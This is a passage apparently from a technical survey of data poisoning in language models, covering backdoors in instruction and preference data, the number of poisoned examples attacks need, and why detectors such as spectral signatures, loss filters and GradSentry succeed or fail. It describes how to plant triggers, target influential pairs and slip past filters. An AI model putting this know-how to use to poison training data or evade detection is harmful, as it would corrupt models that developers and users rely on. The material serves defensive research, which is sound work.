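At 1% poison, the representation that worked for one model failed completely for the other. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't run this comparison to choose a representation. Removing most of the poison also didn't always disable the backdoor. In the case where context vectors revealed 64.5% of the poison, roughly 1,750 poisoned functions stayed in the training set, and the backdoor still worked 88.6% of the time after retraining.

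## Experiments on poisoned instruction data

A function name is a few words long, but a response in instruction data can be several paragraphs long. Data with longer outputs has even less of the structure that helped defenders find poisoned images.

### What free text changes

Without class labels, a defender must either treat the whole dataset as one varied group or divide it into smaller groups, such as by topic or task. Dividing it can make the poison harder to detect. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples from another task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned responses mentioned something of the attacker's choice, such as Guatemala. These 10 were the only training examples for their task, so a defender who sorted the data by task would have no clean examples in that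 group to compare them with.

These attacks need no trigger, because the task itself sets off the behaviour. In the configuration that worked best on each model, 11 of 12 models produced the planted content in more than 70% of responses to the target task. The average over all configurations was 38.8%. On other tasks, the content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of responses on average, and scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

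The defender must also choose which internal activations to examine. A model with 32 layers produces 6,400 vectors for a 200-token response, one for each token at each layer. The last token's vector can reflect the whole response, but it may also contain a massive activation caused by a full stop. Averaging the vectors over all the tokens dilutes the effect of a short planted phrase.

Finally, the defender doesn't know what behaviour the attacker wants. A backdoored image classifier gives the wrong class, but a poisoned language model might insert a link, refuse to discuss a topic, write insecure code or reveal other users' data. Without knowing the behaviour, a defender can't search for it or check whether removing suspicious examples has stopped it.

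### A near-constant number of poisoned examples

Most of the theorems describe the attacker by the contamination fraction, ε. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than the fraction for backdoors. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter in the main comparison and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger.

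They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 means noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

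The fine-tuning experiments use data closer to ordinary instruction data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. The models still behaved normally when the prompt had no trigger or contained only a similar-looking string.

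The extra clean examples were harmless instructions with ordinary answers, so they never contradicted the backdoor. The experiments also included harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, but always in equal number to the poisoned examples. The result therefore fits Manoj and Blum's theorem, in which the number of poisoned examples sufficient for a backdoor doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. The result doesn't show that extra clean data would be useless if it paired the trigger with proper refusals.

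The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the behaviour and the training method. In *PoisonForge*, the average attack success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, but 4.7% when training changed all the weights. The two methods used different learning rates, which may explain part of the gap. Computing the loss on the prompt as well as the response reduced average success from 38.6% to 17.7%. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

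### Guarantees when ε shrinks

If an attacker always needs about 250 examples, ε falls as the dataset grows. The table shows how this affects several results from earlier sections.

| Quantity | 10,000 examples | 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination fraction with 250 poisoned examples | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| Error bound for a robust mean, of order √ε | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| Displacement at which the top eigenvector becomes informative, in 4,096 dimensions | 5 standard deviations | 16 standard deviations |
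| Clean examples flagged at a 1% false positive rate | about 100 | about 10,000 |

The guarantee for the mean becomes ten times stronger, but the backdoor may work just as well, since it hardly moves the mean.

When the number of poisoned examples is fixed, detection becomes harder as the dataset grows, because the displacement needed to get a useful top eigenvector increases with the fourth root of the dataset's size.

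If a detector catches all 250 poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, about 72% of the examples it flags in the smaller dataset are poisoned, compared with only 2.4% in the larger one. In the larger dataset, the 250 extra flags are also only about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the number of clean examples flagged, so even testing whether the dataset contains poison is uncertain.

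A filter's success therefore depends on how many poisoned examples it leaves behind. If an attack needs more than 100 poisoned examples to work, removing 90% of them would probably stop an attacker who planted 250, because only 25 would remain. The same filter would leave 250 in place if the attacker had planted 2,500.

### Spectral signatures on code generators

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested detectors on models that write Python from English descriptions. The attack replaced secure code with vulnerable code that did the same job. It left the descriptions unchanged and used no trigger.

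Improta trained three small models on about 1,200 examples, up to 20% of them poisoned. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags). A perfect detector scores 1. The first three score columns are for spectral signatures on each model, and the last is for Semgrep, a program that scans code for known insecure patterns.

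| Poison rate | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | AST-T5 | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| 15% | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

Flagging a random tenth of the data would score about 0.07 when 5% of it is poisoned and 0.13 when 20% is. The spectral method therefore did no better than chance on CodeBERT at any poisoning rate, or on AST-T5 at rates up to 15%. Its best score, 0.34, means it caught about 60 of 240 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged about as many clean ones. It also flagged 10% of the examples in a dataset with no poison.

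The choice of representation may explain much of this failure. Improta used the output of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the description. The attacker changed only the code, so the encoder produced the same output for a description whether its code was secure or vulnerable. The method could find poison only if the attacker had chosen unusual descriptions, or if training on the poison had changed how the encoder represented those descriptions.

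Activation clustering, which splits examples into two groups according to the model's internal activations, did little better. Its best F1 score was 0.40, when 20% of the data was poisoned. On clean data, one version wrongly flagged 61% of the examples.

Semgrep did best because it examined the code itself. With 20% of the examples poisoned, it found 149 of the 240 poisoned ones, and on the clean dataset it flagged 91 of 1,200. But it works only if the defender knows that the attacker wants insecure code and has a list of insecure patterns, and no comparable list exists for slanted answers about politics.

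### Tuning spectral signatures

Triggers leave a stronger signal for the spectral method to detect, but the results depend heavily on the method's settings. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested 28 combinations of settings against nine attacks, covering three kinds of trigger at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The settings were the number of singular vectors, the model that supplied the representations and the share of data to remove. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time.

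For two-thirds of the attacks, other settings worked better than the usual ones. In those cases, the best settings reduced the attack's success rate after retraining by a further 42 percentage points on average. For one attack with 5% of the data poisoned, the success rate stayed at 100% with the usual settings but fell to 4.3% with the best ones.

A real defender would have trouble finding those settings, because no combination was best for every attack and measuring an attack's success requires knowing the trigger. Recall was also a poor guide, since it correlated only weakly with the attack's success after retraining. Removing more of the poison therefore doesn't necessarily protect the model better.

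### Anomaly detectors and quality checks

An attacker may also contribute examples that look like ordinary conversations. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies an attack that makes a model more likely to reveal prompts contributed by other users. With 100 poisoned examples added to 5,040 benign ones, the share of mathematics questions that an attacker could recover almost word for word from one model rose from 2.38% to 8.44%.

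One study ran three text anomaly detectors on the prompts, on the responses and on both together. Each detector flagged the most unusual 2% of the texts. In five of the nine tests, the detector found no poison. The best result came from CVDD, a detector that learns what normal text looks like, when it examined only the responses. It caught 38.8% of the poison, and 36.9% of the texts it flagged were poisoned, for an F1 score of 0.378.

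Removing that share would leave about 61 of the 100 poisoned examples. In a separate test on the same model, 50 poisoned examples raised the recovery rate to 8.84%, slightly higher than with 100. So the best filter would probably do little to stop the attack.

Furukawa and Oprea also asked a language model to judge each example for relevance, safety and privacy. Of the examples it flagged, 1.7% were poisoned, about the same as the 1.9% in the whole dataset, so the judge did no better than chance. Each poisoned example was a plausible exchange, and the harm came from the combined effect of training on them.

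### Filtering by loss

Another common filter removes the examples with the highest loss, on the assumption that a model learns ordinary examples faster than poisoned ones. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) tested this on an attack that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic. They fine-tuned Llama-7B for six epochs on 10,000 examples, 1% of which were poisoned.

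Removing the half of the data with the highest loss eliminated 48% of the poison, slightly less than the 50% that random deletion would remove on average. If 100 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, about 52 poisoned examples would remain among 5,000, so the contamination fraction would rise from 1% to 1.04%.

Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples had low loss because earlier safety training had already taught the model to refuse. The attack only had to extend refusal to a new topic. High loss may still reveal other kinds of poison, such as outputs that the model would never otherwise produce.

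### GradSentry

The best detection results come from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*. Their method scores each example separately, using the gradient that it would produce in training. It examines the gradient of the model's output matrix, which converts internal activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For a text of T tokens, this gradient is

G = sum over t of (pₜ − eₜ)hₜᵀ.

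Here pₜ is the list of the model's probabilities for every possible token at position t, eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and hₜ is the activation vector at that position. Each position therefore adds its prediction error multiplied by the activations that produced it.

GradSentry then works as follows:

1. Compute G for one example and keep only the first eighth of its rows and columns, to save time.
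2. Find the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along its main directions.
3. Divide each by their total, so that qⱼ = σⱼ/(σ₁ + … + σ₁₆).
4. Calculate the spectral entropy, H = −(q₁ log q₁ + … + q₁₆ log q₁₆)/log 16.
5. After scoring all the examples, look for two peaks in the distribution of scores and remove every example above the lowest point between them. If there are no clear peaks, use a cutoff of 0.7.

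The score is 0 if one direction accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. It is 0.5 if four directions are equally strong and the rest are zero.

Zhao and colleagues assume that poisoned examples have higher entropy than clean ones. They argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already knows, while a poisoned one also requires the model to learn to connect the trigger with the planted output. This extra learning spreads the gradient over more directions. Experiments support this assumption, but no theorem does. The method doesn't need an upper limit on ε, and because it scores each example separately, poison is no harder to score when it is rare.

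In the main tests, Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of each of four question-answering datasets, which had 3,401 to 5,000 training examples each. Three of the four attacks used inserted words or sentences as triggers, and the fourth used a biblical writing style. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Filtering reduced the attacks' success rates from between 50% and 99.5% to zero.

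GradSentry also found all the poison at every rate tested, from 1% to 90%. When most of the data were poisoned, its average F1 score was 0.99, while two methods based on clustering scored 0.5 or less. In a separate test, GradSentry still worked when training updated all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA.

False positives varied more between datasets. When there was no poison, GradSentry wrongly flagged between 0.06% and 0.6% of the examples on three of the four datasets, but 10.6% on the fourth, WebQA. If it caught all 500 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000, 89% of its flags would be correct at a 0.06% false positive rate, but only 4.5% at WebQA's rate.

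The choice of layer mattered greatly. With 10% poison, the output matrix gave an F1 score of 0.998, while one matrix in a middle layer gave 0.18, the same score as flagging every example. That middle-layer matrix would have reached 0.95 with the best cutoff, but a defender couldn't have found that cutoff without knowing which examples were poisoned.

### Response length as another explanation

All of the attacks in the GradSentry experiments appended the same phrase inviting the user to click a link, which made the poisoned responses longer. Judging by the formula for G, this extra length could explain much of the result. Each token adds a rank-one matrix, so a response of T tokens can produce at most T non-zero singular values. If the loss covers only the response, as is common in instruction tuning, a seven-token answer can't score above log 7/log 16, or 0.70. The best cutoffs on three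 of the four datasets were about 0.75, so at those cutoffs the method could not have flagged such a short answer.

Question-answering datasets contain many short answers, but ordinary instruction data contain essays, explanations and programs that easily exceed 16 tokens. The limit on short responses would not help separate clean examples from poison there. A fairer test would use poisoned and clean responses of the same length.

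Zhao and colleagues tested an attack designed with knowledge of their method. It added ordinary text to the prompt and kept part of the correct answer in the response, but still ended with the link. GradSentry again found every poisoned example. They did not test an attacker who directly optimises the poison to lower its entropy, and they limit their claim of robustness accordingly.

### Auditing the trained model

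Another approach is to examine the trained model for clues about what to search for in the data. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from, without using the training data. They measure how much the two models' predictions differ on 141 candidate tasks and select the three with the largest differences. They then sample responses and look for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses but in none of the original model's.

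The audit was tested on 108 Llama models, each trained on 1,000 benign examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones from attacks like those in PoisonForge. It named the correct task for 56 of the models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time. It flagged one of 30 clean models.

The audit doesn't identify training examples, but the words it returns could help a defender find them. When Sun and colleagues specified which task to examine, the audit's top candidate was the exact planted text for 21 of the 72 models with a fixed word or sentence. Searching 1,010 training examples for "Guatemala" would leave few to read. In another case, the audit detected an attack through the word "shiny", which appeared in three of the ten poisoned responses and none of the benign ones, so searching for it would miss the other seven.

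More varied training data made the audit less reliable. The method identified the correct task for eight of 12 poisoned models when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but for at most two when it covered 40 or 100. Ordinary fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour on so many tasks that the target usually fell out of the top three. Checking the top ten brought the number back to eight but took more than three times as much computation in the second stage.

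### Differences in the threat models

These studies can't be ranked by F1 score alone because they gave the defender different advantages. The table compares the attacks and shows whether each study included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence.

| Study | What the poisoned examples contained | Poison rate | Main result | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improta | Insecure code, with no trigger | 5–20% | Best spectral F1 score of 0.34 | No |
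| *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* | Code containing a trigger | 1–10% | Usual settings not the best for two-thirds of attacks | No |
| Furukawa and Oprea | Ordinary-looking mathematics exchanges | 1.9% | Best F1 score of 0.378 | No |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | Refusals on a chosen topic | 1% | Deleting half the data removed 48% of the poison | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | A trigger and an added link | 1–90% | Found all the poison | One |
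| *Localize-and-Detect* | Planted words in responses to one task | 1–4.8% | Named the target task for 56 of 108 models | On 12 models |

The attack with "adaptive" triggers in *Optimizing Spectral Signature* still counts as fixed because the triggers adapt to the surrounding code, not to the defence.

The studies that reported poor detection did not test adaptive attacks, which strengthens their results because the detectors failed even on poison that nobody had designed to evade them. The omission matters more for studies that reported good detection. GradSentry's perfect recall applies to one conspicuous output and one attempt to hide it, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work against an attacker who can choose a different output.

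## Experiments on poisoned preference data

A label flip adds no new text, so detectors that look for unusual text or representations have less evidence to use in preference data than in instruction data.

### Symmetric scores and label flips

Flipping a pair reverses its difference vector v but doesn't change the length of v or vvᵀ. Nor does it change any symmetric score, meaning one that treats the two responses alike, such as the distance between them, their combined length or how strange the prompt is. If an attacker flips pairs at random, the flipped pairs have the same distribution of scores as the rest, so a detector based on the score does no better than chance. A defender can still use a symmetric score to find the pairs that would do the most damage if flipped, and Trim-K, the defence of Yang and colleagues, uses the length of v in this way.

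The covariance does change slightly, because it measures spread around the mean. Let M be the average of vvᵀ and m the average of v, so that the covariance is M − mmᵀ. Suppose the attacker flips a share ε of the pairs, and the average of v over those pairs was a. Then M stays the same and m becomes m − 2εa. Along a direction u, the variance changes by

4ε(u·m)(u·a) − 4ε²(u·a)².

The first term is zero if the clean data show no average preference along u. In that case flips reduce the variance, while a spectral method tests for an increase. The reduction is also tiny, since 4ε² is 0.0001 at ε = 0.5%.

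A two-feature example shows what is left to detect. Suppose the differences in politeness and length between the two responses in a pair are each either 1 or −1, and annotators choose the politer response 70% of the time and ignore length. The attacker picks ten of 1,000 pairs, all with a chosen response that was both politer and longer, and flips their labels.

| v (politeness, length) | Pairs before | Pairs after |
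|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 350 | 340 |
| (1, −1) | 350 | 350 |
| (−1, −1) | 150 | 160 |
| (−1, 1) | 150 | 150 |

After the flips, every vector still has length √2 and M is still the identity matrix. The mean moves from (0.4, 0) to (0.38, −0.02), but chance alone would move each coordinate by about 0.03. The variance in politeness rises from 0.84 to 0.856. Ten of the 160 pairs at (−1, −1) are flipped, and their vectors are identical to the other 150, so no method that uses only v can pick them out.

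The defender needs other information, such as each pair's topic or annotator. If all ten flips are in one topic with 20 pairs, the politer response wins about four of those pairs instead of 14. Honest annotators would produce a result that low only about six times in a million. The calculation is the same if all ten flips come from one annotator who labelled 20 pairs.

A trusted reward model that favours politeness is less useful here. Its rankings conflict with 310 labels, but only 3% of those are flips, because honest annotators often disagree with the majority.

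The loss on a pair and the direction of its gradient also depend on the label, but both are computed with a model that has trained on the flipped labels and may have learned them.

### Backdoors in reward models

Early experiments measured how much preference data an attacker must poison. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests of any kind. They used the harmlessness portion of Anthropic's preference data, in which the annotator who wrote each prompt also chose between the responses. They poisoned a pair by adding the trigger to its prompt and flipping its label.

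The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the harmless response the higher score.

| Poisoned share of the data | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 212 poisoned pairs were enough to make the reward model score the harmful response higher in most cases where the trigger was present. Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the poisoning, even when a tenth of the data was poisoned.

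The language model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained it against the poisoned reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in classic RLHF. For models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor generally appeared only when at least 5% of the pairs were poisoned, but 3% was enough if PPO ran for two passes over the data instead of one, or if the attack covered only one topic. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists small amounts of poison because it already has to tolerate disagreement between annotators.

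They assumed that nobody checked the labels, and they tested no detectors. They also point out that searching for harmful prompts would not help, because this kind of dataset includes them on purpose.

### Detection tests on DPO

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used the same 42,537 pairs to attack DPO and then tried to find the poisoned pairs. They trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters each. Their backdoor pairs again combined a trigger with a flipped label.

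The attack needed much less poisoned data when the attacker chose influential pairs, those on which a model trained on clean data most strongly favoured the original label. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful Llama 2's responses to triggered prompts were after five passes over the data.

| Poisoned share | Random pairs | Influential pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
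| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data using influential pairs did as much harm as poisoning 4% using random pairs. The effect depended on repeated training, since the 0.5% attack scored only 2.09 after two passes. The most influential pairs also differed between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, but Llama 2's most influential pairs hardly overlapped with either model's. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train may therefore need more poison.

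Pathmanathan and colleagues tested three kinds of filter on data in which 5% of the pairs, about 2,130, were poisoned. This is ten times the smallest share at which the attack worked, which should have made the poison easier to find.

**Spectral scores.** *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) ranked preference pairs by how strongly their representations aligned with the top singular vector, then examined the top 10%. It tested representations from each of Mistral's last two layers, and neither layer separated poisoned pairs from clean ones.

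A likely explanation for this failure is that some directions had far more ordinary variance than others, which whitening might have corrected. The symmetry of v doesn't explain it, because the trigger changes the prompt and so could have changed the representation. The dataset was also large enough. If the clean representations had equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions, the top eigenvector would start to carry information about 5% poison once the poison was displaced by about 2.6 standard deviations. The experiment tested the original spectral method, not SPECTRE, so it doesn't show that every spectral method would fail.

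**Gradient clusters.** An existing defence for image classifiers groups examples by their gradients and deletes small, isolated groups. Pathmanathan and colleagues divided the last-layer gradients of a Llama model into five or ten clusters at several points in training. The only clusters that were mostly poison contained one to five pairs. Deleting such a cluster would remove at most about 0.2% of the poison.

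Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison, whether the attacker had chosen pairs at random, by influence or by their gradients. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poison when the attacker had chosen pairs by influence, but did poorly in the other two cases. A plausible reason is that influential pairs contain two very different responses, so a model that has learned the backdoor can fit their flipped labels very confidently.

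Even removing 60% of the poison would probably not protect the model. About 850 poisoned pairs would remain, which is 2.2% of the remaining data and four times the number of pairs in the 0.5% attack. The defender would also have to know in advance to delete the pairs the model fits best, which include the clearest honest preferences.

Feature-based filters have also struggled with correctly labelled preference poison in models that process images and text, according to *DPOison-VL* (2026).

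### Flips without a trigger

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that making a model generally harmful without a trigger was much harder. Even when targeting influential pairs, the attacker had to flip about 25% of the labels, which had the same effect as flipping 50% at random.

An attack this large would be easy to detect with trusted judgments, although most individual flips would go undetected. Suppose honest labels disagree with a trusted judge 30% of the time. Randomly flipping 25% of the labels raises disagreement to 40%, and by the earlier formula about 230 pairs are enough to detect the change. Targeting labels that agreed with the judge would raise disagreement further.

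A narrower goal takes fewer flips, as Shi and colleagues showed with reward models in *SAFER*. They flipped labels in a set of about 102,000 safety-related pairs and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The table gives the results for their 1-billion-parameter model. "Targeted" flips are in the pairs that most strongly taught safe behaviour.

| Labels flipped | Safety, random flips | Safety, targeted flips | Chat, random flips | Chat, targeted flips |
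|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |

About 500 targeted flips reduced safety accuracy by 9 points and left ordinary chat accuracy almost unchanged. Random flips hardly affected safety even at 5%. The experiment covered only reward models, so it doesn't show how much the flips would have harmed a language model trained with them.

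A defender also can't infer the number of flipped labels from the damage. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a method for turning one poisoned dataset into another that produces the same reward function with fewer flips.

### PoisonBench and later attacks

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in *POISONBENCH*. In one set of attacks, 3% of the HH-RLHF pairs contained a trigger and a preferred response that mentioned a brand or political subject. The average increase in mentions after the trigger ranged from 0.7 to 82 percentage points across models. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less in others. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

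Fu and colleagues describe the logarithm of the mention rate as rising linearly with the share of poisoned data. For Qwen-1.5-14b, their fitted line implies that each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the rate of Tesla mentions by 4.7. However, the line predicts actual rates poorly. At 3% poison, it predicts that 6% of responses mention Tesla, but about 65% did in the main experiment.

In a second set of attacks, Fu and colleagues flipped the labels and added a trigger in 5% of the UltraFeedback pairs. They chose pairs whose two responses were close in overall quality but far apart on one quality, such as helpfulness. In the helpfulness attack, the two responses differed by 0.2 points in average overall score but by 1.9 points in helpfulness. A defender who checked these labels with a general reward model would see little reason to question them, so the check has to measure the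 specific quality that the attacker wants to damage.

The benchmark also tested rDPO, the correction for random flips, against a backdoor. On Llama-2-7b, the trigger lowered scores for helpfulness and harmlessness by an average of 28.6 points under rDPO, compared with 30.0 under plain DPO. The drop was smaller, 22.7 points, under another training method, IPO, possibly because IPO is less prone to overfitting.

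Removing a known trigger may not be enough either. Fu and colleagues added a line stating the year to every prompt, using 2024 or 2025 for poisoned pairs and 2022 or 2023 for clean ones. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which had not appeared in training. A defender who searched the data for strings associated with bad responses would find only two of the four years that triggered the behaviour.

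More recent results suggest that learning a poisoned preference doesn't always lead a model to act on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapted the PoisonBench training procedure and poisoned 10% of the training pairs. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's response on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time for Pythia and 7% for Qwen. One explanation in the paper is that DPO rewards a model for making one response more probable relative to another, and a model can do this while remaining unlikely to write the preferred response.

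### Features inside a reward model

Shi and colleagues rank pairs using the meaning of the responses, so their method can distinguish a flipped pair from the original. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. They trained theirs on a reward model's activations and gave it 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

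The method identified the features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected responses, then used GPT-4o to score how closely each one related to safety. GPT-4o and human raters had given identical scores to more than 80% of a random sample of 500 features. The method kept 32 features, some linked to safe behaviour and others to unsafe behaviour.

For each response, let Φ be the total activity of the safe features minus that of the unsafe ones, and let T be the length of the text in tokens. The score of a pair is

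Φ⁺/T⁺ − Φ⁻/T⁻,

where the plus sign marks the response labelled better. A flip exchanges the two terms and so reverses the sign of the score.

This suggests a way to find targeted flips. The pairs that contribute most to safe behaviour have the highest scores, so they should have some of the lowest once flipped. Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pairs only from ordinary data without planted flips, so the gain in safety accuracy described earlier comes from removing ordinary errors or unhelpful pairs. The gain is also small. Accuracy was 1.2 points higher after removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs than after removing a random 4%, and with 740 comparisons in the safety test, chance alone produces errors of about one point.

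An attacker could also target a quality that the 32 features don't cover, such as honesty about sources. The features also come from a reward model trained on the same preference data, so enough poison could change them. A fair test would flip some preference labels before training the reward model and count how many of them the score flags.

### Agreement between reward models

COBRA, a 2025 framework, trains several reward models on separate subsets of the data and checks whether their judgments agree. The amount of protection depends on how the defender divides the data.

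If the subsets don't overlap, each poisoned pair can affect only one model. With 212 poisoned pairs, a majority vote among 425 models is safe whenever all the unaffected models agree. But dividing 42,537 pairs among 425 models leaves only 100 pairs for each, which is probably too few to train a useful reward model.

With ten random subsets, each model gets about 4,250 pairs, about 21 of them poisoned, and the poisoned share is still 0.5%. If the share determines whether an attack works, all ten models may learn the backdoor and agree with one another. If the number of poisoned pairs matters more, as Souly and colleagues found for instruction data, 21 may be too few to implant the backdoor. Rando and Tramèr varied the share of poison, as did Pathmanathan and colleagues, but neither group varied the size of the dataset, so their experiments don't show which matters more.

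Dividing the data by annotator gives better protection against corrupt annotators. Suppose ten of 200 annotators are corrupt, and the defender sorts them all into 21 groups and trains one model on each group's labels. At most ten groups contain a corrupt annotator, so at least 11 models train only on honest labels, with about 2,000 pairs each. The corrupt annotators then can't change the majority vote on any question where those 11 models agree.

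*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) uses agreement differently. Two reward models check the training pairs that each other selects and filter out those that seem wrongly labelled. This improved RewardBench scores by up to 9.94 points when 40% of the labels were noisy. The result may not hold for poisoned data, because two models that have both learned the same backdoor could fail to filter out each other's poisoned pairs.

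### Noisy labels and adversarial labels

Many methods for cleaning preference data look for labels that conflict with the overall pattern. This works for scattered mistakes, which a model has trouble learning, but an attacker can make the false labels form a pattern of their own.

The method of Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, shows the difference. It treats corrupted labels as rare outliers and lets the reward model explain them away. Let Δ be the reward of the response labelled better minus that of the other. In a simple form of the method, each pair also has its own correction δ, and training minimises the sum over pairs of

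−log σ(Δ + δ) + λ|δ|.

The penalty λ keeps most corrections at zero. Increasing δ from zero lowers the first term at a rate of σ(−Δ), the probability the model gives the opposite label, and raises the second term at a rate of λ. The correction is therefore nonzero only when that probability is above λ, and it then caps the pair's influence on training at λ.

With λ = 0.6, for example, a label to which the model gives a probability of 5% has an influence of 0.6 instead of 0.95. But if the model has learned a backdoor and gives a poisoned label a probability of 95%, the correction stays at zero. The method then treats the poisoned pair like a clean one that the model fits well. The high-loss filter that Pathmanathan and colleagues tested has the same weakness.

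Other methods estimate how reliable each annotator is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* uses these estimates to infer the true labels, and gives more weight to pairs on which annotators agree. This can limit the influence of a single dishonest annotator when several people label each pair. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, only one person labelled each pair, so there is no agreement to measure.

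Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues argue that filtering out unreliable sources fails against annotators who systematically give wrong answers. An annotator who is wrong 95% of the time is as informative as one who is right 95% of the time, if the defender knows to reverse the answers. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns the reward model and a trust value for each annotator at the same time.

An annotator who lies only occasionally is harder to identify. Suppose honest annotators agree with the majority on 70% of pairs, and each labels 500. A corrupt annotator answers honestly except on 25 pairs that contain a trigger, and on those chooses the response the majority would reject. If the annotator would otherwise have agreed with the majority on all 25, the agreement rate falls from 70% to 65%. Among 200 honest annotators, one or two would score that low by chance. The defender would have to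 compare the annotator's answers on triggered prompts with those on other prompts, which requires knowing or guessing the trigger.

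## Experiments with poison that resembles clean data

Spectral methods work only if the poisoned examples lie some distance from the clean ones in representation space. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed with image classifiers that a backdoor can succeed without this separation.

When poison resembles clean data, the gap Δ between the clean and poisoned means gets smaller, which shrinks the term ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ in the covariance of a poisoned class. If the two means coincide, the poison can raise the variance only if it is more widely spread than the clean data. Spreading the poison over several directions also weakens the signal, even when each poisoned example stays far from the clean mean.

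### A detector with an AUROC of 0.81

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, measured how well detectors work on preference poison that looks clean. They studied BadReward, an attack on text-to-image models. Each preference pair has a prompt, two images and a label saying which image is better. The attack makes the model add an unwanted concept when the prompt contains a common phrase. For example, the model might add blood to pictures of traffic accidents. In the version they tested against detectors, the attacker submits pairs of images but doesn't control the labels.

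With 2% of the pairs poisoned, the concept appeared in 41% to 97% of the images for triggered prompts in 22 of 24 combinations of model, training method and concept. Checking the labels would not have helped, because when three annotators judged 120 of the poisoned pairs without knowing their origin, the majority chose the attacker's label for 92% of them and flagged only one pair as anomalous.

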